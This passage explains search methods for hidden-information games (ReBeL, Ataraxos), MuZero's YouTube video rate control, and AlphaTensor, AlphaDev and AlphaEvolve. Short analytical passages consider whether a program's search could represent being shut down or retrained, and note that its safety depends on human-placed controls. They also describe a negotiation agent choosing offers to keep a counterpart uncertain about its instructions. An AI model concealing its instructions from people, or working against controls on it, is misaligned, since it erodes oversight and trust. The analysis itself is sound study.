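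In a real game, the opponent's policy is unknown, so ReBeL's beliefs may be wrong. Assuming that the opponent follows the policy from the latest search would be risky. If that search returned 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors, always playing paper would be a best reply, and an opponent who knew the algorithm could win every time with scissors. ReBeL instead picks a round of the search at random and assumes that both players follow the trial policies from that round. A single search may then recommend always playing rock, but the recommendations average out to an equilibrium over all the random choices.

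Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 7,500 hands, it beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by an average of 0.165 ± 0.069 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hand. They kept the poker code private, partly because people could use it to cheat.

### Student of Games

ReBeL searches to a fixed depth, which suits poker better than chess. In *Student of Games* (2021), Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues combined CFR with a tree that grows toward promising moves, as AlphaZero's does. Their program alternates between running CFR on the current tree and expanding it. To expand the tree, it draws possible hands from the beliefs and follows a path down the tree, choosing actions with an equal mixture of PUCT and the current CFR policy, until it reaches a new public state to add.

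The researchers trained the program separately on four games. In one of them, Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive around a map of London and see his location only on certain turns.

| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, both with 60,000 simulations | 172 Elo points weaker |
| Go | AlphaZero, both with 16,000 simulations | 1,169 Elo points weaker |
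| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Slumbot, a strong public poker program | Won 0.007 big blinds per hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, the best earlier program, with 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games with 400 simulations |

The program plays all four games well, but specialists are stronger in three of them. In poker, ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 0.045 big blinds per hand, and Supremus, a program designed for poker, had beaten Slumbot by 0.176. Schmid and colleagues think the program trails in chess and Go because MCTS is more efficient when nothing is hidden. CFR goes back over the whole tree in every round, so its total work grows with the square of the number of rounds.

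### What the search learns and what programmers supply

As Kubíček and Lisý point out, ReBeL and Student of Games both need the exact rules of the game to build their trees and keep track of beliefs. They also have to consider every possible private hand. Texas hold'em has 1,326, which is manageable. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Two projects from 2025 deal with this in different ways:

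| Part of the search | ReBeL and Student of Games | LAMIR (Kubíček and Lisý) | Ataraxos (Sokota and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows a move | Written rules | Learned | Written rules |
| Which moves are legal | Written rules | Learned | Written rules |
| Possible hidden information | Complete list | Learned groups of similar situations | Samples from a learned network |
| Value of a position | Learned | Learned | Learned |

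LAMIR extends MuZero to hidden information. Its dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move for each player, and returns both players' next hidden states, the reward and whether the game is over. Another network sorts each player's possible situations into a limited number of groups, so that CFR has fewer cases to consider. The programmers supply the CFR algorithm and, during training, a simulator that reveals both players' private information. During play, LAMIR has no access to the simulator or the rules. It has no chance nodes, so it isn't designed for games like poker.

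Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR on versions of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid numbered cards for prizes without seeing each other's bids. It won between 54% and 80% of games against policies trained with a leading method that doesn't search. In a small version with enough groups for every situation, it learned the structure of the game almost perfectly, and most of the remaining weakness came from errors in the predicted rewards. The larger versions were too big to run the same search with the real rules, so the results don't show how much strength LAMIR loses by using a learned model.

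Earlier attempts at search had failed in Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which left search out because there were too many possible arrangements of the pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) added search in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, learns one network for arranging its pieces, one for choosing moves and evaluating positions, and one for predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the third network and tries out candidate moves in an exact, hand-written simulator. The move network plays both sides for up to 40 plies, and the program averages the resulting values. It then shifts the move network's probabilities toward the moves that did best, with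 a penalty for large shifts.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It took little more than a second per move and cost less than $8,000 to train. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The match was a better test than a single game, but a much weaker one than KataGo faced against the trained adversaries that beat it.

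Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 Elo with the move network alone to 2,218, but search without the penalty scored only 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that search uses the move network to predict the opponent, and in that case it exploits quirks in the network that real opponents don't share. KataGo's adversary benefited from the same kind of prediction because its opponent really was KataGo. Replacing the trained belief network with one based on random play lowered the rating only to 2,148, and the margins of error overlap, so it is unclear how much the trained network's better guesses contribute.

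Strong play in games with hidden information doesn't always require search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network that beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game without building a search tree.

### The player's own policy inside the search

A node in AlphaZero's search tree contains a board, while a node in ReBeL's also contains what the opponent should believe about ReBeL's cards. Those beliefs depend on how ReBeL would play every hand it might hold, so its search includes a representation of the program itself as a policy, a table of probabilities for game moves. ReBeL's training even assumes that both players know each other's policies and search algorithms.

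This is why these programs bluff. If a player bets only with strong hands, a sensible opponent folds whenever she bets. Betting with some weak hands makes her bets harder to read and her strong hands more profitable. ReBeL chooses moves partly for their effect on another player's beliefs, which a chess engine doesn't need to do. However, those beliefs are the ones an ideal player would calculate with Bayes' rule, and the search has no model of a particular person who might be tired, angry or easy to fool.

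The program appears in its own search only as a policy. The tree doesn't represent the computer, the code or the people running it. The available actions are moves such as folding and raising, so the search can't consider what would happen if someone switched the program off or retrained it. The mathematics assumes that the opponent knows the algorithm, and no action in the search can change that assumption. The same calculation would apply to a person who took over the program's seat with the same cards and betting history.

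The boundary depends on what the designers count as private information. Brown and colleagues suggest negotiation as a future application. A buyer's program might have instructions to pay no more than a certain price, and the seller would have beliefs about that limit. The search would choose offers partly to keep the seller uncertain about the program's instructions. Unless the designers included more, the search would represent those instructions only as a price.

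Hidden information also complicates the human check in Karnofsky's argument. *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, a Polish news report from RMF24 on Ataraxos, quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the program's designers. He wants people to decide whether to act on such a program's recommendations, and to be able to assess the basis for them first. In chess, a user can reject one move and judge the alternative on the same board. In poker, a user who rejects every bluff as reckless also makes her good hands less profitable, since opponents who notice will stop calling her bets. She can't judge a recommended bluff from her own cards alone, because its value depends on how often she would bet with other hands.

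## MuZero applied to video compression

MuZero's first large commercial use was in YouTube's video software. Before a website can stream a video, a program called an encoder has to compress it, and the encoder's rate control decides how much detail to keep in each frame. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make this decision for VP9, a video format that YouTube uses widely.

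### Rationing bits

An encoder saves space by predicting each frame from frames it has already encoded and storing only the errors in the prediction. It converts the errors to a list of numbers, divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 4, the numbers 37 and 7 become 9 and 2, which the viewer's device turns back into 36 and 8. With a step size of 20, they become 2 and 0, which it turns back into 40 and 0. The larger step loses more detail, but the smaller numbers it produces take fewer bits to store.

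VP9 sets the step size for each frame through a quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255. A low QP gives a sharp picture but uses many bits. The user sets a target bitrate for the whole video, such as 512 kilobits per second, which allows 320 kilobytes for a five-second clip. Rate control must choose the QPs that give the best quality within that limit.

The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

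PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones. Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

Suppose a video has two frames, a quiet one followed by a busy one, and a budget of 100 kilobits. The quiet frame's MSE is 400 divided by the kilobits spent on it. The busy frame is harder to compress, so its MSE is 3,600 divided by its kilobits.

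| Kilobits for the quiet frame | Kilobits left for the busy frame | MSE, quiet frame | MSE, busy frame | PSNR of the whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 5.3 | 144 | 29.4 dB |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 72 | 32.1 dB |
| 25 | 75 | 16 | 48 | 33.1 dB |

The encoder processes the frames in order and can't reclaim bits it has already used, so encoding the first frame at very high quality leaves too few bits to encode the second well.

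Real frames also depend on one another. If the second frame copies most of its content from the first, extra bits on the first improve both. In one of Mandhane and colleagues' clips, MuZero raised the quality of a single reference frame, and all the frames after it improved. A good choice of QP must therefore account for effects many frames later, so the team treated rate control as a planning problem.

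### What the controller observes and does

The standard VP9 encoder, the open-source library libvpx, can process a video in two passes. The first measures how much motion each frame contains and how hard the frame is to predict. The second selects the reference frames and then encodes all the frames in order. Mandhane and colleagues' controller, MuZero-RC, replaces only the encoder's method of choosing quantization parameters (QPs).

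Before each frame is encoded, MuZero-RC receives the first-pass measurements for the entire video, the quality, size and QP of every frame encoded so far, the type of the next frame, the target bitrate, and the share of the budget already used. It does not receive the pictures. MuZero's three functions work as before. The hidden state has 512 numbers, and the possible moves are the 256 QPs.

An encoder is software, so the search could have run it to find out exactly what each QP leads to, much as AlphaZero's search applies the rules of chess. But training involved encoding 400 million frames, with 200 simulations for each. Running the encoder in every simulation would have meant about 80 billion more encodings, and the team was already using 3,000 processor cores for encoding.

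Mandhane and colleagues also trained the model to predict the quality and size of the last frame, and the quality and bitrate of the finished video. The original MuZero had no equivalent predictions. They found these predictions crucial. The reward is a single win or loss at the end of a video, which gives very little information about how one QP affected one frame. An engineer can also compare the predictions with the real encoder's output, unlike the 512 numbers of the hidden state.

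The search runs only during training. Rate control has to be fast, so in tests the trained controller used the QP to which the policy network gave the highest probability. In most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, leaving out the search after training reduced performance only slightly.

### Why a weighted reward was hard to set

The obvious reward would be the quality of the video minus a penalty for its size:

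reward = PSNR − λ × (bitrate − target)

The weight λ sets how many decibels count as equal to one kilobit per second. Across the training videos, an additional kilobit per second raised PSNR by about 0.005 decibels on average, so 0.005 might seem a sensible value for λ.

But no single weight is right for every video and every target. Near the target bitrate, an additional kilobit per second might add 0.002 decibels to the quality of a recorded lecture and 0.010 to that of a football match. With λ at 0.005, the program would get a higher reward by staying well below the target on the lecture and exceeding it on the football match.

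Mandhane and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts λ automatically during training, and needed several rounds of tuning to get a stable result. The resulting controller came within 5% of the target bitrate in only 0.68% of cases and exceeded it by more than 5% in about a quarter. For the same PSNR, its videos needed about three and a half times as many bits as libvpx's. Someone more invested in the method might have tuned it better, but the problem with using a single weight would remain.

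### Competing with its own past results

The team's solution, self-competition, scores each attempt against the program's earlier attempts at the same video with the same target. The program keeps running averages of the PSNR and overshoot, the amount by which the bitrate exceeds the target. If either the new attempt or the average is over the target, the program compares overshoots, and the new attempt gets +1 if its overshoot is no larger than the average and −1 otherwise. If both are within the target, the program compares PSNR instead.

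In this made-up series of attempts at one video, the average starts at 30 decibels with no overshoot, and each update gives the newest result a weight of 0.9, as in the paper's pseudocode.

| Attempt | PSNR | Overshoot (kbps) | Average PSNR before | Average overshoot before | Deciding comparison | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 | +40 | 30.0 | 0 | Overshoot | −1 |
| 2 | 32.0 | +10 | 32.7 | +36 | Overshoot | +1 |
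| 3 | 31.5 | −20 | 32.1 | +12.6 | Overshoot | +1 |
| 4 | 31.9 | −4 | 31.6 | −16.7 | PSNR | +1 |
| 5 | 31.7 | −2 | 31.9 | −5.3 | PSNR | −1 |

The first attempt has the best picture quality but still loses because it exceeds the bitrate limit. Quality counts only once the program meets that limit. After that, each improvement raises the standard for the next attempt, much as in self-play.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is mathematically still a weighted reward, with a weight of 1. But the weight now applies to wins and losses instead of decibels and kilobits, so the same value suits both easy and hard videos. The method requires more encoding, because the program has to encode every video several times at every target bitrate before the average means much. Mandhane and colleagues warn that the method might not scale to very large collections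 of videos.

The paper also tests an "augmented" version, which replaces PSNR in the comparison with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. This lets the program win by saving bits when it can't improve the picture. The augmented version uses a fixed weight again, but the weight does less harm here because it only matters once the video is within its budget, and each result is still compared only with earlier results for the same video.

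### Six percent in the paper, four percent on YouTube

The test set consisted of 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos, resized to 480p, a fairly low resolution. The team encoded each clip at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kilobits per second and calculated how many bits each version saved on average at the same measured quality.

| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
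|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | (baseline) | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal SSIM | (baseline) | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| Bits saved at equal VMAF | (baseline) | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Cases over the target bitrate | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Cases over it by more than 5% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Cases within 5% of the target | 71% | 84% | 70% |

The headline figure of 6.28% uses PSNR, the measure the program trained on. SSIM and VMAF are meant to reflect what viewers notice more closely than PSNR does. By VMAF, the same controller saves less than a third as much, so viewers may benefit considerably less than the headline figure suggests.

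Some of the savings came from better planning. In one clip, the scene changes near the end, when libvpx has already used up its bit budget and has to encode the last frames badly. MuZero-RC had saved bits over the first 140 frames. It had learned to use the first-pass measurements, which cover the whole video and so showed that the change was coming.

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a different average saving, 4% on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Live traffic here means videos that users watch, not live broadcasts, which an encoder can't process twice. DeepMind doesn't explain the difference. Real traffic includes longer videos and other resolutions, and the announcement doesn't specify the quality measure or the version of the controller. The plain version's 4.72% is close to this 4%, but that could be a coincidence.

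No outside group appears to have checked either number. The 2026 survey only reprints the paper's results. Other researchers could try to repeat the paper's test, because the clips and libvpx are public, but only Google can measure the saving on YouTube.

### Slideshows

Team members interviewed by Kahn (2022) for *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* said the system was already running on most YouTube videos. They also said that encoders usually spend the most bits on the first frame of a scene and on a reference frame about ten frames later, but that with MuZero, one of the two was often enough.

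MuZero did badly on slideshows. It often gave more bits to the brief transitions, where the picture changes most, than to the slides people want to look at. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules for slideshows.

Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, attributed the mistake to the program's lack of knowledge about how people experience video. That would make it a fault in the objective, since PSNR counts every frame equally and doesn't measure what viewers care about. But a slide stays on the screen for many frames, so a blurry one ought to lower the PSNR as well. The network may instead have learned to handle this kind of video poorly because it was rare in training. It isn't clear from the interview which explanation is right. Either way, people noticed the problem in the finished videos and corrected it by writing rules, much as Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing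 too early.

### Later use and possible replacement

Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that by June 2023 MuZero was also helping decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. Google DeepMind reported further savings but gave no separate figure for them. Its undated overview of AlphaZero and MuZero still describes MuZero's work on YouTube in the present tense.

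Newer formats are replacing VP9. AOMedia, the industry alliance behind AV1, quotes a YouTube engineering director as saying that in March 2026, AV1 versions existed for over 90% of the site's catalog, weighted by watch time. YouTube plans to start streaming in the next format, AV2, as early as 2027. VP9 versions may still exist alongside the AV1 ones, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much video compressed with MuZero remains.

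It is unclear whether MuZero has been used with AV1. AOMedia's *Add APIs to allow external rate control*, a code change with a 2025 copyright notice, lets an outside model choose the QPs and frame groups in the AV1 encoder, and the VP9 library has a similar interface. But the AV1 code doesn't name a model. Researchers are also applying reinforcement learning to codecs that are neural networks, as in *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026).

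### Decisions that nobody reviews

A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second needs at least 18,000 QPs, and no person looks at them before the encoder uses them. The fifth reason for calling an engine a tool, that others act on its output, therefore doesn't apply here. By Karnofsky's formula, the controller is an agent, like the walking robot.

Few people would call a video encoder an agent, though, and the fifth reason had failed long before MuZero, because the old rate control in libvpx also set every QP without human approval. Yudkowsky's example of cars that adjust their own fuel mix is similar.

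MuZero changed the first two reasons. During training, a learned model replaced the encoder inside the search, and a learned evaluation scored the results. Yet the finished controller can do no more than the old one could. Through the AV1 interface, the model returns only a QP from 0 to 255 for each frame, or −1 to leave the choice to the encoder. At worst, its choices produce an ugly or oversized file, and an engineer can encode the original again.

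This safety comes from the controls that people connected to the program, not from the algorithm. Kahn also reports that in late 2020 the US Air Force used an open-source version of MuZero to operate the radar of a modified U-2 spy plane during a simulated strike. DeepMind was not involved.

The reward also affects what the model needs to represent. MuZero-RC's reward depends only on the compressed file, which the training program scores before anyone watches it, so its model does not need to represent viewers. If YouTube rewarded the same controller for how long people kept watching, its actions would still be numbers from 0 to 255, but its model would need to represent viewers' reactions to a blurred frame, like the players' reactions in the chess-coaching example.

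## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: matrix multiplication and sorting as games

DeepMind has also used AlphaZero's method to find new algorithms. AlphaTensor (2022) looks for ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev (2023) looks for ways to sort short lists. Both turn the problem into a single-player game. A successful game produces an algorithm that people can check before using it.

### Multiplying with fewer multiplications

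A matrix is a grid of numbers. The method taught in school for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, gives a third matrix C with these entries:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

(The numbering runs from left to right, starting with the top row.)

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, although it needs more additions. Saving one multiplication matters because the a's and b's can themselves be matrices. A program can cut two large matrices into four blocks each, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then apply it again inside each block. Two 4×4 matrices then take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For n×n matrices, the work grows roughly as n^2.807 instead of n³. Neural networks, computer graphics and scientific programs multiply large matrices constantly, so even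 small savings are valuable.

### Strassen's method as seven moves

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) bases its game on a standard description of matrix multiplication as a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the grid is 4×4×4, with one axis for the a's, one for the b's and one for the c's. The entry at (aᵢ, bⱼ, cₖ) is 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ, and 0 otherwise. The four equations above contain eight products, so eight of the 64 entries are 1.

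A move consists of three lists of coefficients, u, v and w. The list u defines a combination of the a's, and v defines a combination of the b's. The algorithm multiplies these two combinations once, and w determines which c's the product is added to or subtracted from. As a tensor, the move has the number uᵢvⱼwₖ at position (aᵢ, bⱼ, cₖ). Mathematicians call this a rank-one term and write it u ⊗ v ⊗ w.

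The player subtracts each move from the tensor and tries to reach a tensor of zeros. If the player succeeds, the moves add up to the original tensor, so they give a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size. The method uses one multiplication for each move.

Here is Strassen's method as a game:

| Move | Multiplication | Where the result goes | Nonzero entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
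| Start | | | 8 |
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | +c₁, +c₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | +c₃, −c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | +c₂, +c₄ | 12 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | +c₁, +c₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | −c₁, +c₂ | 8 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | +c₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | +c₁ | 0 |

In move 1, each of the three lists is (1, 0, 0, 1). The move puts four products into both c₁ and c₄, which makes eight entries, but only a₁b₁ in c₁ and a₄b₄ in c₄ belong there. Subtracting the move clears those two and creates six new entries of −1, which later moves have to cancel. Terms cancel in the same way in c₂, which is the sum of the results of moves 3 and 5, a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ and a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The a₁b₄ terms cancel, leaving the correct a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

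The school method takes eight moves in this game, each of which clears one entry. After four moves it has four nonzero entries left while Strassen's method has ten, yet Strassen's method is closer to the end. Counting the nonzero entries is therefore a poor evaluation function, much as counting pieces can be in chess. Finding the smallest number of moves is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every tensor. Both difficulties make the game a natural candidate for a learned evaluation.

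### How AlphaTensor plays

AlphaTensor's network takes the current tensor and returns suggested moves and an estimate of the final score. The player loses one point per move. If the player hasn't reduced the tensor to zero by the move limit, it loses more points, based on an upper limit for how many more moves the remaining tensor would need. The search uses exact rules, as in AlphaZero, since subtracting a move is simple arithmetic.

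The researchers restricted the coefficients to a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Even so, a move for 4×4 matrices has 48 coefficients, so there are 5⁴⁸ (about 3.6 × 10³³) possible moves. AlphaTensor therefore searches only a sample of moves drawn from its policy network, as Sampled MuZero does.

In a two-player game, a program needs a move that does well on average or against the best replies. TensorGame, as the researchers called it, has no opponent and no randomness, and one very good game is worth more than many decent ones. AlphaTensor's network therefore predicts a range of possible scores for each tensor, and the search uses an optimistic value from that range instead of the average.

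Breaking a tensor into a few moves is hard, but it is easy to make a tensor with a known solution by adding up randomly chosen moves. The team generated 5 million such examples and trained the network on them as well as on its own games. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the tensors that represent matrix multiplication.

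Changing the basis also gives every multiplication problem many equivalent forms, and AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of them. It needed to succeed in only one, because a short solution in any form converts into an equally short solution to the original problem. Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on every size up to 5×5, which took about a week.

### Records and the arithmetic behind them

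| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | Best method before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | Standard | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Standard | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |

The most famous result is the 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in about 50 years. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted products are easier to remove there because anything that appears twice cancels out. On ordinary whole numbers, the method reliably gives only whether each entry of the answer is odd or even. AlphaTensor did not beat Strassen's 49 for ordinary numbers, which some news reports missed. Its method with 76 multiplications for 4×5 by 5×5 matrices does work for ordinary numbers.

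Applying the 47-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks lowers the exponent for large matrices from 2.807 to 2.778, again only modulo 2. Theorists know of methods with an exponent of about 2.373, but these have no practical use.

AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in standard arithmetic. Mathematicians had known only the one that applies Strassen's method twice. By combining the program's results for small matrices, the team improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

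In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found ways to multiply small n × n matrices of this kind by a list of n numbers with few multiplications. The researchers noticed a pattern in these methods, extended it to every n, and proved that it always works. The general method needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, compared with about n² for earlier ones. For n = 10, that is 54 instead of roughly 100.

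### Better results within days

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two researchers in Austria, took three days to improve on one of these records, according to Quanta Magazine (2022). In *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), they started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 and used a conventional computer search to reduce it to 95. They also applied this technique to the 64-multiplication school method for 4×4 matrices and found a new method with 47.

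The second result detracts more from AlphaTensor's achievement because the search used nothing AlphaTensor had found, although Kauers and Moosbauer knew from its success that 47 multiplications were possible. The computer scientist Josh Alman told Quanta Magazine that AlphaTensor was "a proof of concept for something that could become a breakthrough", which seems about right.

The technique, now known as flip graph search, is much simpler than AlphaTensor. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, describes its two basic steps. If two moves have the same u, the program can rewrite them as

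u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w)

This step, a flip, changes the moves but not their total, so the method remains correct. After many flips, two moves may happen to share two of their three lists. The program can then merge them and save a multiplication:

u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ v ⊗ (w + w′)

Flip graph search uses no value network, policy network or training. It starts with a correct method and every step preserves correctness, so there is no risk of failing to reach zero.

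### Sorting one instruction at a time

AlphaDev applies the same idea to assembly programs, which consist of the elementary instructions a processor carries out. One instruction might copy a number from memory into a register (a small storage slot in the processor), compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues chose routines that sort three, four or five numbers because programs that sort long lists call these short routines repeatedly.

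The game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction. The network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after the program runs on a set of test lists. The reward depends on how many numbers end up in the right place and on how short or fast the program is. One wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program, so the game is hard to explore at random.

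Measuring a program's speed reliably requires many runs on real computers, so the researchers gave the network a separate output that predicts the speed. They had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs that AlphaDev generated.

The table compares AlphaDev's routines with the best human-designed ones. The last column comes from separate training runs in which the reward depended on measured time instead of length.

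| Routine | Instructions, human design | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved when trained for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | Not applicable |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | Not applicable |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 | Not applicable |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

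One of AlphaDev's savings comes in sorting three numbers, A, B and C. The human-designed routine first compares B and C and swaps them if necessary, so that B is no larger than C. Later it computes the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's routine saves one instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B, because C can't be smaller than B by then. Mankowitz and colleagues also searched all possible programs for sorting three numbers, about 10³² before shortcuts reduced the number, and confirmed that none has fewer than 17 instructions.

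The team translated the routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to LLVM, an open-source project whose standard C++ library is widely used. After a review, the maintainers accepted them, the first change to these parts of the library in over a decade. For five numbers, the team submitted a version with 43 instructions instead of the shortest one because it led to more efficient C++ code.

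### How much AlphaDev gained

The new library code was up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. A program that sorts long lists spends most of its time on other steps, so most users won't notice the difference. But Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day, so small time savings add up.

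The 70% also overstates how much AlphaDev discovered. Part of the gain comes from avoiding branches, points where the processor must choose between two sections of code and may lose time by guessing wrong. The human-designed routines in the table already avoided branches when sorting a fixed number of elements. Compared with them, AlphaDev saved one instruction out of 18, none out of 28 and four out of 46. The paper attributes the library's improvement to both the lack of branches and the new trick, but doesn't give the share of each.

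It is also unclear whether these routines required AlphaZero's method. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which randomly changes an assembly program and usually keeps the changes that improve it. When it started from a good human-designed routine, it matched AlphaDev for sorting three, four and five numbers with less computation. Good starting routines were available, so the simpler method could have produced equally short versions of everything that went into the library.

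The case for AlphaDev over random search is stronger on the harder tasks. Starting from nothing, the random search found none of the best routines for lists of fixed length and no correct routine for lists of variable length. For variable lengths, AlphaDev's routines were faster even when the random search started from a good human design. In the worst case, AlphaDev examined 12 million programs, while the random search examined 31 trillion. These comparisons use DeepMind's own version of the random search, though the team adapted and tuned it for sorting.

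### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication with a different method. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, replaced the game, the tree search and the specially trained network with a language model that edits programs. The user supplies a first version of a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

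1. Take some earlier programs and their scores from a database.
2. Show them to the language model and ask for an improvement.
3. Run the changed program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Add the program and its score to the database.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than writing out the methods directly. The researchers gave it an ordinary optimization program that starts with random lists u, v and w and gradually adjusts them until they add up to the right tensor. The language model improved this program through a series of 15 changes, which included adding random noise and pushing the coefficients toward whole and half numbers. The score depended on the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number. To rule out approximate solutions, the evaluator rounded the coefficients to the nearest whole or half number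 before checking the result.

AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for 4×5 by 5×6 matrices from 93 to 90. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the existing records of 23 and 93.

Its best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method with 47 works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The 48-multiplication method also works for matrices of real numbers, but its intermediate calculations use complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three or four real multiplications, so it doesn't automatically save work for most users. Novikov and colleagues also point out that some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but these can't be applied repeatedly to blocks, and that repeated use is the main attraction of Strassen's approach.

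Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### The records in 2026

Language models have not replaced conventional search. In June 2026, Perminov reported that flip graph search, combined with a way of building large methods from small ones, had improved the records for 207 of the 680 sizes up to 16×16.

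One of his examples shows how the assembly works. Known methods multiply 2×3 by 3×4 matrices with 20 multiplications and 2×4 by 4×2 matrices with 14. Using the second method for each multiplication in the first gives a method for 4×12 by 12×8 matrices with 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But eight of the first method's 20 multiplications form four pairs that share a factor. Each pair can be combined into one slightly larger matrix multiplication, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 2 × 14 = 28. The four pairs save eight multiplications, leaving 272.

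Perminov also criticizes the methods that AI systems find because their coefficients are often fractions, large whole numbers or complex numbers, which make extra work for the hardware. For 84 matrix sizes, he found methods that use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, where the known methods had needed others.

The record for multiplying 3×3 matrices is still 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether 22 would be enough. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of different methods that use 23, found by numerical optimization and flip graph search. Nearly all the numbers in this field are also upper limits. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) notes that a method its search finds may not be the shortest.

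### Correct answers and the right reward

AlphaTensor's network can misjudge a tensor as badly as KataGo's misjudges a ring of stones, but while KataGo loses the game, AlphaTensor may only miss a shorter method. The network's error can't make a wrong method pass as correct, because anyone can add up the moves and compare the total with the original tensor. For 4×4 matrices, a computer can check all 4,096 entries almost instantly without the network.

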